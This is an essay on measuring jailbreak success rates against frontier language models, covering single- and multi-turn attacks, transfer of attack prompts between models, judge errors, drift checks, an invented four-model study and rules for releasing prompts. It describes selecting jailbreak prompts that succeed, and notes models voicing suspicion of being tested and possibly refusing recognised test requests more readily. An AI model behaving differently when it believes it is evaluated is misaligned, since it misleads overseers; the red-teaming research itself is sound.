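The models rank very differently under single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite has nearly twice the ASR of Gemini 3 Pro with single prompts, but about a ninth of it over several turns. The samples are large enough that chance can't explain this reversal, or the gap between the two versions of Grok, which differ only in whether reasoning is on. A paper that named the model only as "Grok 4.1 Fast", without giving this setting, would be impossible to reproduce.

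It is less clear that the extra turns caused the change in order. Giving an attacker more turns should not, in general, make a model safer, yet all three Nova models had ASRs 26 to 35 points lower in multi-turn attacks than with single prompts. The two tests apparently used different requests. The categories for single prompts include profanity and specialised advice, while those for longer attacks include murder and bomb threats. If Nova 2 Lite answers mild requests freely and refuses serious ones, the difference in requests alone could explain its result. Sending the same requests in both formats would isolate the effect of the number of turns.

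The single prompts also resemble a transfer test with an unknown source model, because Cisco's team assembled them partly from attack prompts with high success rates. If those rates came from tests on particular models, those models and their close relatives will look more vulnerable than models the team did not use for selection.

The multi-turn results can't reliably separate models with similar ASRs. Each model faced about 466 attacks, so an ASR of 12% has a margin of error of roughly 3 points if the attacks are independent. But the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, and if all the attacks in a conversation had the same outcome, the margin would be 6.5 points. Six models scored between 11.2% and 13.5%, which is too close to rank them under either assumption. Conley and Chang give approximate intervals and warn that repeating the tests could change the ranking. They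 took the success labels from an earlier stage of Cisco's work without rechecking them, so judge errors that differ between models would add to this uncertainty.

Independent figures for GPT-5.2 show how much the results of two multi-turn tests can differ. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models, found a baseline ASR of 4.3% and a multi-turn ASR of 78.5%. Cisco's rates were 4.7% and 23.5%. The two lower rates are close, though Promptfoo's baseline may use a different kind of prompt from Cisco's. The multi-turn rates differ by 55 percentage points, more than the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in Cisco's own tests. Multi-turn attacks vary widely, and the result depends on who or what writes the attacker's messages and how many turns the attacker gets.

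Larger public benchmarks reduce sampling error but don't solve this problem. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, has over 43,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, but as Conley and Chang point out, its developers limited it to single-turn conversations.

The rates reported for *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% for GPT-5.1 and 47.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The reliability of this ordering depends on how many independent attack prompts were used. With 50 per model, neither the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 nor the gap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro would be statistically significant. With 100 per model, both would be, the second only narrowly. A larger sample would be needed if many of the prompts were built from a few templates, and no sample would be large enough if the judge made different errors on the three models.

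Public competitions collect attack prompts from many people, so the results depend less on one search program. The study of indirect prompt injections that draws on such a competition also re-sent the attacks to other models, so transfer can be measured. However, competitors normally choose which models to attack. If most of them concentrate on one model, most of the prompts will have been written against it, and an average over the whole pool will mainly describe transfer from that model.

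Government institutes and independent organisations can sometimes test a model before its release. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design did this with the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Testing the underlying model keeps Fable's filters and substitutes from confusing the results, but other teams can't repeat the work without the same access. Stated suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in both versions' outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, so Anthropic considers the two versions' behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model might refuse a test request it recognises more readily than a real attacker's request, and a second team using the same public prompts would get the same reassuring result.

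## A complete design for comparing transfer across frontier models

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether attack prompts selected on each of four frontier models, A, B, C and D, succeed equally often on the other three. Each source model has three pairs of targets to compare, which makes 12 comparisons in all. The design below runs from the first decisions to the published report and uses invented results.

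### Decisions before data collection

Each comparison estimates how much two target models differ in the chance that a single response meets the success criterion. The response is to a harmful request of the kind in the test set, made with an attack prompt that the researcher selected for that request on a given source model. "Model" here means the service available through the public API at its default settings, including any filters, so a blocked prompt counts as a failed attack.

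The researcher also decides how large a difference would matter. This study uses 15 percentage points, partly because a difference of that size was judged enough to change a customer's choice of model, and partly because detecting 10 points would take more than twice as many requests and human labels. Two targets count as different if the interval for the difference excludes zero, and as equal for practical purposes if the whole interval lies between −15 and 15. An interval from 2 to 12 would meet both conditions, showing a real difference that is too small to matter, while one from −5 to 20 would leave the question open. Without this threshold, a study too small to find a difference could be mistaken for evidence that none exists.

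The researcher registers these decisions publicly before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that this matters more for language models than for human subjects, because another version of an experiment takes seconds to run and costs pennies, and researchers need not report the versions they drop. She simulated 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Researchers using her template record exact model versions, complete prompts, the judge's instructions, the rules for refused or malformed responses, and the history of pilot tests. In a transfer study, that history should include every template, judge and model that the researcher tried and abandoned.

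The researcher could register the following exclusion rules. The software retries a failed call up to three times and records the response as missing if every retry fails. The analysis excludes a request from a comparison if either target returned fewer than three responses to it. If a provider suspends the account, the researcher pauses testing on all four models. A request that turns out to be harmless stays in the main analysis and is excluded only from the sensitivity check.

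Researchers will still discover mistakes in their plans. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a strict policy of never editing a registered file after running the experiments, even to fix a flaw. Whenever someone updates the project, software also recalculates the file's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the file changes.

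Registering a test of models that don't exist yet is an even stronger commitment. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports a pilot on 14 released models, a registration on 25 March 2026, and then tests of six later models. Only the first of those six, Grok 4.20, counted as the confirmatory test. A transfer study could do the same with each developer's next release. The researcher could not have tuned the design to those models' results, but would have to wait for four releases.

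### Selecting and sending the attack prompts

The researcher draws 300 requests at random from public test sets, after two people have checked that a helpful answer would violate the usage policies of all four developers. Each request is combined with eight templates chosen at random from 40 published jailbreak templates, and every source gets the same eight prompts. Each source responds twice to each prompt, and the researcher keeps the prompt with the most successes for that source, breaking ties at random. If all eight fail, the researcher still keeps one, so every source contributes 300 prompts and every comparison covers the same requests.

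The researcher then sets the selection responses aside, because the winning prompts scored well on them partly by luck. All four models, including the source, give five new responses to each selected prompt. A different judge scores these, following Nguyen and colleagues' advice to separate the final evaluation from the one that guides the attack. Otherwise, the same weakness in a judge could get a prompt selected and then raise its final score.

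| Purpose | Calculation | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting prompts | 300 requests × 8 candidates × 4 sources × 2 responses | 19,200 |
| Attack | 300 requests × 4 sources × 4 models × 5 responses | 24,000 |
| No-attack control | 300 requests × 4 models × 5 responses | 6,000 |
| Drift checks | 40 reference prompts × 4 models × 5 responses × 5 rounds | 4,000 |

The control matters because an attack can have less effect than its success rate suggests, or even the opposite effect. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first unchanged and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so more than half of the unsafe responses under attack would probably have occurred without it. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, possibly because they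 had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

Testing takes five consecutive days, and each day the software collects one of the five responses for every combination of prompt and model. Each day is therefore a complete copy of the experiment, with 4,800 attack responses and 1,200 controls. The software shuffles the prompts and sends each one to the four models in random order within a few minutes, making about one call per minute to each model. If a provider changes its service on the third day, the change affects prompts from all four sources alike. If the researcher instead tested one model on Monday and another on Friday, the change would look like a difference between models.

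The study also needs the providers' permission, since jailbreak tests may break their terms of service. Permission makes account suspension less likely, but the researcher should ask each provider to confirm that the account has the same filters as an ordinary customer's.

### Checking for drift

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints (access points to hosted models) every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 1% per endpoint per week. If the four models changed at the same rate, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one changed during a given week. The rate for frontier models may be quite different, because 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models.

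The drift check uses 40 reference prompts. Thirty are attack prompts that succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time in a pilot, and ten are harmless requests, which can reveal a new filter or a general increase in refusals. The researcher sends all 40 before selection, after selection, and on the first, third and fifth days of testing. The first two rounds show whether a source changed between selection and testing. The later rounds give a quick warning of drift during the study, and the five daily copies of the main experiment allow a more precise check afterwards.

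With five responses to each of the 30 attack prompts, comparing two rounds gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 15 percentage points in a model's success rate. Cheaper methods can detect smaller changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a check that compares new answers with a recorded baseline. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, on text generated from the same prompts at different times. These methods can show that a service changed, but not whether it became easier to jailbreak, so the reference attack prompts are still necessary.

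A single changed answer does not prove drift. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) repeated some of its tests on Claude Opus 5 and a Gemini model. The overall rates stayed within the original intervals, but in one set of 18 items, the individual verdicts matched on only 11 for one model and 15 for the other. If the reference results shift by more than chance can explain, the registered rule is to repeat the affected days for all four models.

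The software also records the model identifier returned with each response. The physics study stopped whenever this identifier was wrong. If a service sends some prompts to a substitute model, it's better to log the substitution and continue, because customers would receive the substitute's answer too.

### Judging and human labels

One judge at temperature 0 scores all 30,000 attack and control responses. A free first check is to count how many of each model's responses the judge puts in each category. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes small judges that agreed with a frontier judge on nearly four-fifths of responses but classed compliant answers as evasive, which understated jailbreak success more than twentyfold. This count would have revealed the error, because the "compliant" category was nearly empty.

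People then label 200 attack responses from each target model, 100 that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. They don't see the model's name, the source or the judge's verdict. If two people each spend two minutes on every response, the 800 responses take about 53 hours of work. The labellers should know beforehand what kind of text they will read and be free to stop at any time. The labellers' mistakes carry over into the judge's estimated error rates, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, so the report should state how often the two labellers disagreed.

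Half of the labelled responses had passed the judge, a larger share than in the full data, so the researcher has to reweight them. For model D, the judge passed 29.35% of attack responses. The labellers confirmed 80 of the 100 passes and found 4 real successes among the 100 failures. The estimated true success rate is 0.2935 × 0.80 + 0.7065 × 0.04, or 26.3%. The judge correctly passed 23.5 of those 26.3 percentage points, a true positive rate of 89%, and wrongly passed 5.9 of the remaining 73.7, a false positive rate of 8%.

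| Target | Real among 100 passed | Real among 100 failed | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 5 | 88% | 5.0% |
| B | 90 | 6 | 91% | 6.6% |
| C | 92 | 5 | 83% | 2.2% |
| D | 80 | 4 | 89% | 8.0% |

### The invented results

Each cell gives the judge's rate over 1,500 responses, followed in brackets by the rate after correction for the judge's errors.

| Source | On A | On B | On C | On D |
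|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41.2% (43.7%) | 38.4% (37.8%) | 18.4% (20.2%) | 25.2% (21.2%) |
| B | 24.6% (23.7%) | 55.2% (57.7%) | 17.2% (18.7%) | 25.0% (21.0%) |
| C | 27.4% (27.0%) | 35.2% (34.0%) | 30.6% (35.3%) | 28.8% (25.6%) |
| D | 23.8% (22.7%) | 30.2% (28.1%) | 16.6% (17.9%) | 38.4% (37.4%) |
| No attack | 2.4% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 3.4% |

The control row has no corrected rates because most responses to plain requests are clear refusals, which are easier to judge. Applying D's 8% false positive rate to its 3.4% control rate would give a negative success rate. If the control rates were higher, the researcher would need separate human labels for the control responses.

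In the first row, A's prompts transfer especially well to B, but much of this effect may be because B is easier to break. B also has the highest rate among models other than the source for prompts from C and D. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* contains an extreme case, a grid of attacks on several defences in which the choice of target explained 97.7% of the variance and the choice of source only 0.7%, so the high transfer rates there came from weak defences.

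### One difference that survives and one that doesn't

The prompts selected on A appear to work better on B than on C, by 20.0 points, and better on D than on C, by 6.8 points.

| Step | B minus C | D minus C |
|---|---|---|
| Measured difference | 20.0 | 6.8 |
| 95% interval, resampling requests | 15.7 to 24.3 | 2.9 to 10.7 |
| 95% interval, resampling templates | 14.7 to 25.3 | 1.9 to 11.7 |
| Interval adjusted for 12 comparisons | 12.3 to 27.7 | −0.4 to 14.0 |
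| Difference after judge correction | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| Adjusted interval after judge correction | 5.9 to 29.3 | −10.1 to 12.2 |

The measured difference is the average of 300 paired differences, one for each request, and the first interval comes from resampling these requests. *ASPI* (2026) uses the same paired resampling for attacks on AI agents. Two separate intervals cannot replace an interval for the paired difference. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a different training-data recipe lowered the jailbreak transfer rate by 0.022, but cautions that the two intervals overlap and that it has no paired interval for the difference.

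The second interval comes from resampling whole templates, so it applies to similar templates as well as these 40. For a single source, this also resamples the requests, because each request has only one selected template. An average over several sources would need a method that resamples both templates and requests, because the same request then appears under different templates.

Adjusting for 12 comparisons with Bonferroni's method widens each interval by raising its confidence level from 95% to about 99.6%. *Calculation and rejection diverge* instead applies Holm's method to each family of tests, but Bonferroni's gives simple intervals, which the researcher needs to claim that two models are practically equal. After this adjustment, the difference between D and C is no longer significant. If the researcher had resampled only requests, it would have remained significant, with an adjusted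 interval of 1.1 to 12.5.

Correcting for the judge's errors then removes most of the difference between C and D. The judge wrongly counted 8.0% of failed attacks on D as successes, but only 2.2% on C, and it missed more real successes on C. After correction, C and D are practically equal under the 15-point rule. The difference between B and C shrinks by only 2.4 points and remains significant, although its interval is much wider because it now includes the uncertainty in the 400 human labels.

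All 12 corrected comparisons are:

| Source | Comparison | Difference | Adjusted interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B − C | 17.6 | 6 to 29 | Different |
| A | B − D | 16.6 | 5 to 28 | Different |
| A | D − C | 1.0 | −10 to 12 | Practically equal |
| B | A − C | 5.0 | −6 to 16 | Undecided |
| B | A − D | 2.7 | −8 to 14 | Practically equal |
| B | D − C | 2.3 | −8 to 13 | Practically equal |
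| C | B − A | 6.9 | −5 to 19 | Undecided |
| C | B − D | 8.4 | −3 to 20 | Undecided |
| C | A − D | 1.4 | −10 to 13 | Practically equal |
| D | B − A | 5.3 | −6 to 17 | Undecided |
| D | B − C | 10.1 | −1 to 21 | Undecided |
| D | A − C | 4.8 | −6 to 16 | Undecided |

So attack prompts selected on A do not succeed equally often on the other three models, because B is more vulnerable to them. For the other sources, the study finds no differences but can't rule out all differences that would matter. A standard error of about 4 points gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, so if the true differences are smaller, it would not be surprising for half of the comparisons to end undecided or worse. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, which used six models and 1,497 shared questions, Mandujano Reyes (2026) likewise found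 that claims about which model ranks higher need both pairing and an adjustment for multiple comparisons.

The registered sensitivity check leaves out every request that any model answered at least once without an attack. Suppose there are 38 of these. Among the remaining 262, the difference between B and C for A's prompts is 16.9 points, with an adjusted interval of 4.7 to 29.1, so the main finding does not depend on mild requests. Alternatively, the researcher could fit a mixed-effects logistic model to the individual responses, as *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) does for attacks in several languages. If either check had reversed the finding, the researcher would have to report both results and call the difference uncertain.

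### A design for a small budget

A researcher who can't afford 53,200 responses could use one open-weight source, two closed targets, 100 requests and three responses per prompt. This takes 900 attack responses and 900 controls. The researcher can select the attack prompts and generate the source's third of the responses on their own hardware. With 100 human labels per target and a single registered comparison, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 points.

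The savings come mainly from narrowing the question. The paper can report whether prompts from this source work better on one target than on the other, if the difference is large. It can't compare sources, rank several models or draw conclusions about separate categories of harm. It will rarely be able to claim the two targets are equal, because an interval of about ±12 points fits inside the 15-point limit only if the measured difference is below 3. It also can't report success rates for more than three attempts without extrapolating.

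Beyer and colleagues recommend larger test sets but also present the case against them. Cheap experiments let more people test more ideas, and 100 carefully chosen questions can predict a model's score on the more than 15,000 in MMLU. They add that machine learning has progressed despite flawed measurements. Improvements to image classifiers, for example, have often carried over to quite different data, and image generation advanced rapidly while researchers were criticising its standard metrics.

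This is a good argument for publishing noisy results about new methods, since other researchers will try a promising method and abandon it if it fails. It is much weaker for a claim that one company's model is safer than another's, because customers may act on the claim before anyone repeats the study, and the models may no longer be available by then. Beyer and colleagues' own account of research on attacks against image classifiers also counts against the argument, since faulty evaluations there long obscured which defences worked. Researchers should therefore label a small study as exploratory and use its result to decide what to test next.

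### Where published recommendations conflict

Four papers offer the most detailed advice on measuring jailbreaks, and they start from different questions.

| Paper | Main recommendations | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | State the estimand, check that the requests fit it, report judge errors for each model and attack | Claims that one model or attack is better than another |
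| Beyer and colleagues | Use larger test sets, equal attack effort, several judges and realistic sampling | Comparing new attacks and defences across papers |
| Monteuuis and colleagues | Require repeated success, report the number of verdicts and the judge's temperature | Finding out whether a particular prompt works reliably |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Give the control as many attempts as the attack, report results at several budgets, keep every attempt | Estimating the risk from a persistent user |

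The clearest conflict is over what counts as success. Monteuuis and colleagues count a prompt as successful only if every verdict is harmful, which is the reliability an attacker needs when they can send a prompt only once. Nguyen and colleagues examine how the chance of at least one harmful response grows with repetition, which is the figure a provider needs if it is worried about users who keep trying. The four-model study uses the average over five responses because it measures success on a single attempt. It stores every verdict, so anyone can calculate the other two rates from the same data.

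They also disagree about the target's temperature and the random seed. Monteuuis and colleagues consider both secondary, Nguyen and colleagues want both recorded, and Beyer and colleagues want the temperature to match ordinary use. Reporting these settings takes one line, and anyone replicating the comparison needs them.

Monteuuis and colleagues recommend more than five judge verdicts, Beyer and colleagues recommend at least two popular judges and a manual check of around 100 responses, and Chouldechova and colleagues ask for judge error rates for each target. The error rates matter most for comparing models. Repeated verdicts from a judge that favours C would repeat its bias, and a second judge might share it. A manual check of 100 responses spread over four models would include only 25 from each, too few to find the difference between C and D in the example. It is better suited to checking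 whether a judge can handle a new attack at all.

Beyer and colleagues would also compare attacks at equal effort or equal success rates. In the four-model study, effort is roughly equal because every source gets the same eight candidates and the same number of selection responses. A study comparing GCG with a set of templates would also have to count the computation each attack uses.

Finally, Beyer and colleagues want tests of defences to include harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. Maple and colleagues similarly note that a system that does nothing is trivially safe. The ten harmless reference prompts are enough to notice a sudden change but not to compare refusal rates. A study meant to recommend one of the four models should add a few hundred harmless requests, which add little work because each needs only one response and no attack.

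### A reporting checklist

Nguyen and colleagues' list of records for reproduction covers most of what a second team would need. Combined with Vaccaro's template and the needs of a transfer study, it gives the following checklist:

- the estimand, the success criterion and the smallest difference that matters;
- the registration, its date and hash, the pilot history, and every departure from the plan;
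- the identity and origin of each request, how it entered the sample, and which policies it violates;
- the templates or attack code, the selection budget on each source, the judge used for selection, and what happened to prompts that failed;
- the requested and returned model identifiers, the dates and times of all calls, and whether they went through an API or a website;
- the system prompt, decoding settings, length limit and chat template, or a statement that the provider's defaults applied;
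- the number of responses per prompt, retries, errors, blocked prompts and answers from substitute models;
- the judge's version, instructions, temperature and threshold, with its counts in each category;
- the human labels for each target, how the researcher chose the responses, and how often labellers disagreed;
- the verdict on every response, including source responses and controls;
- the analysis code, the units it resamples, and the number of comparisons;
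- the results of every drift check.

### Releasing prompts and responses

A complete public release would let anyone repeat the study, but it would also tell attackers which prompts work on which current models. Published benchmarks differ in how they handle this conflict. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts, templates and code, and reserve the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Fang and colleagues turn published attacks into runnable code, and acknowledge that this may make misuse easier.

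In the four-model study, the templates are already public, so hiding them would protect very little. The new and dangerous information is which combinations succeed on which models. The researcher can publish the verdicts on all 30,000 responses, with code numbers in place of the template names. Anyone could then recalculate the measured rates, the paired differences and the intervals. If the researcher also publishes the human labels for each response, they could recalculate the judge correction too. They couldn't check whether the judge or the labellers were right without the text of the responses.

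The attack prompts and responses can go into an archive that requires an application. Access rules should state who decides, what applicants must show and how long a decision takes. If only the research team and its partners have access, outsiders who doubt the results cannot test them. Applicants who only want to re-judge the responses need the requests and responses but not the attack prompts, so the archive can grant access to the attack prompts separately.

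A published hash lets those who gain access confirm that nobody has altered the prompts since. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered a study under embargo and gave the start of the registration file's SHA-256 hash, which commits the study to a plan before others can read it. But hashing each jailbreak prompt separately could reveal which ones the researcher selected. With 40 public templates and 300 public requests, there are only 12,000 possible prompts, and anyone could hash them all and look for matches. To prevent this, the researcher can hash the whole file once, or add a long secret string to each prompt before hashing it and keep the strings in the archive.

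Researchers should send the successful prompts to the developers before the paper appears and set a fixed publication date, perhaps 90 days later. They should normally wait until they have collected every response, because telling developers earlier could lead them to make the kind of changes that the drift checks are meant to detect. As an exception, the registration should require researchers to inform the developer at once if a jailbreak reliably produces seriously dangerous instructions, even if this ruins the comparison.
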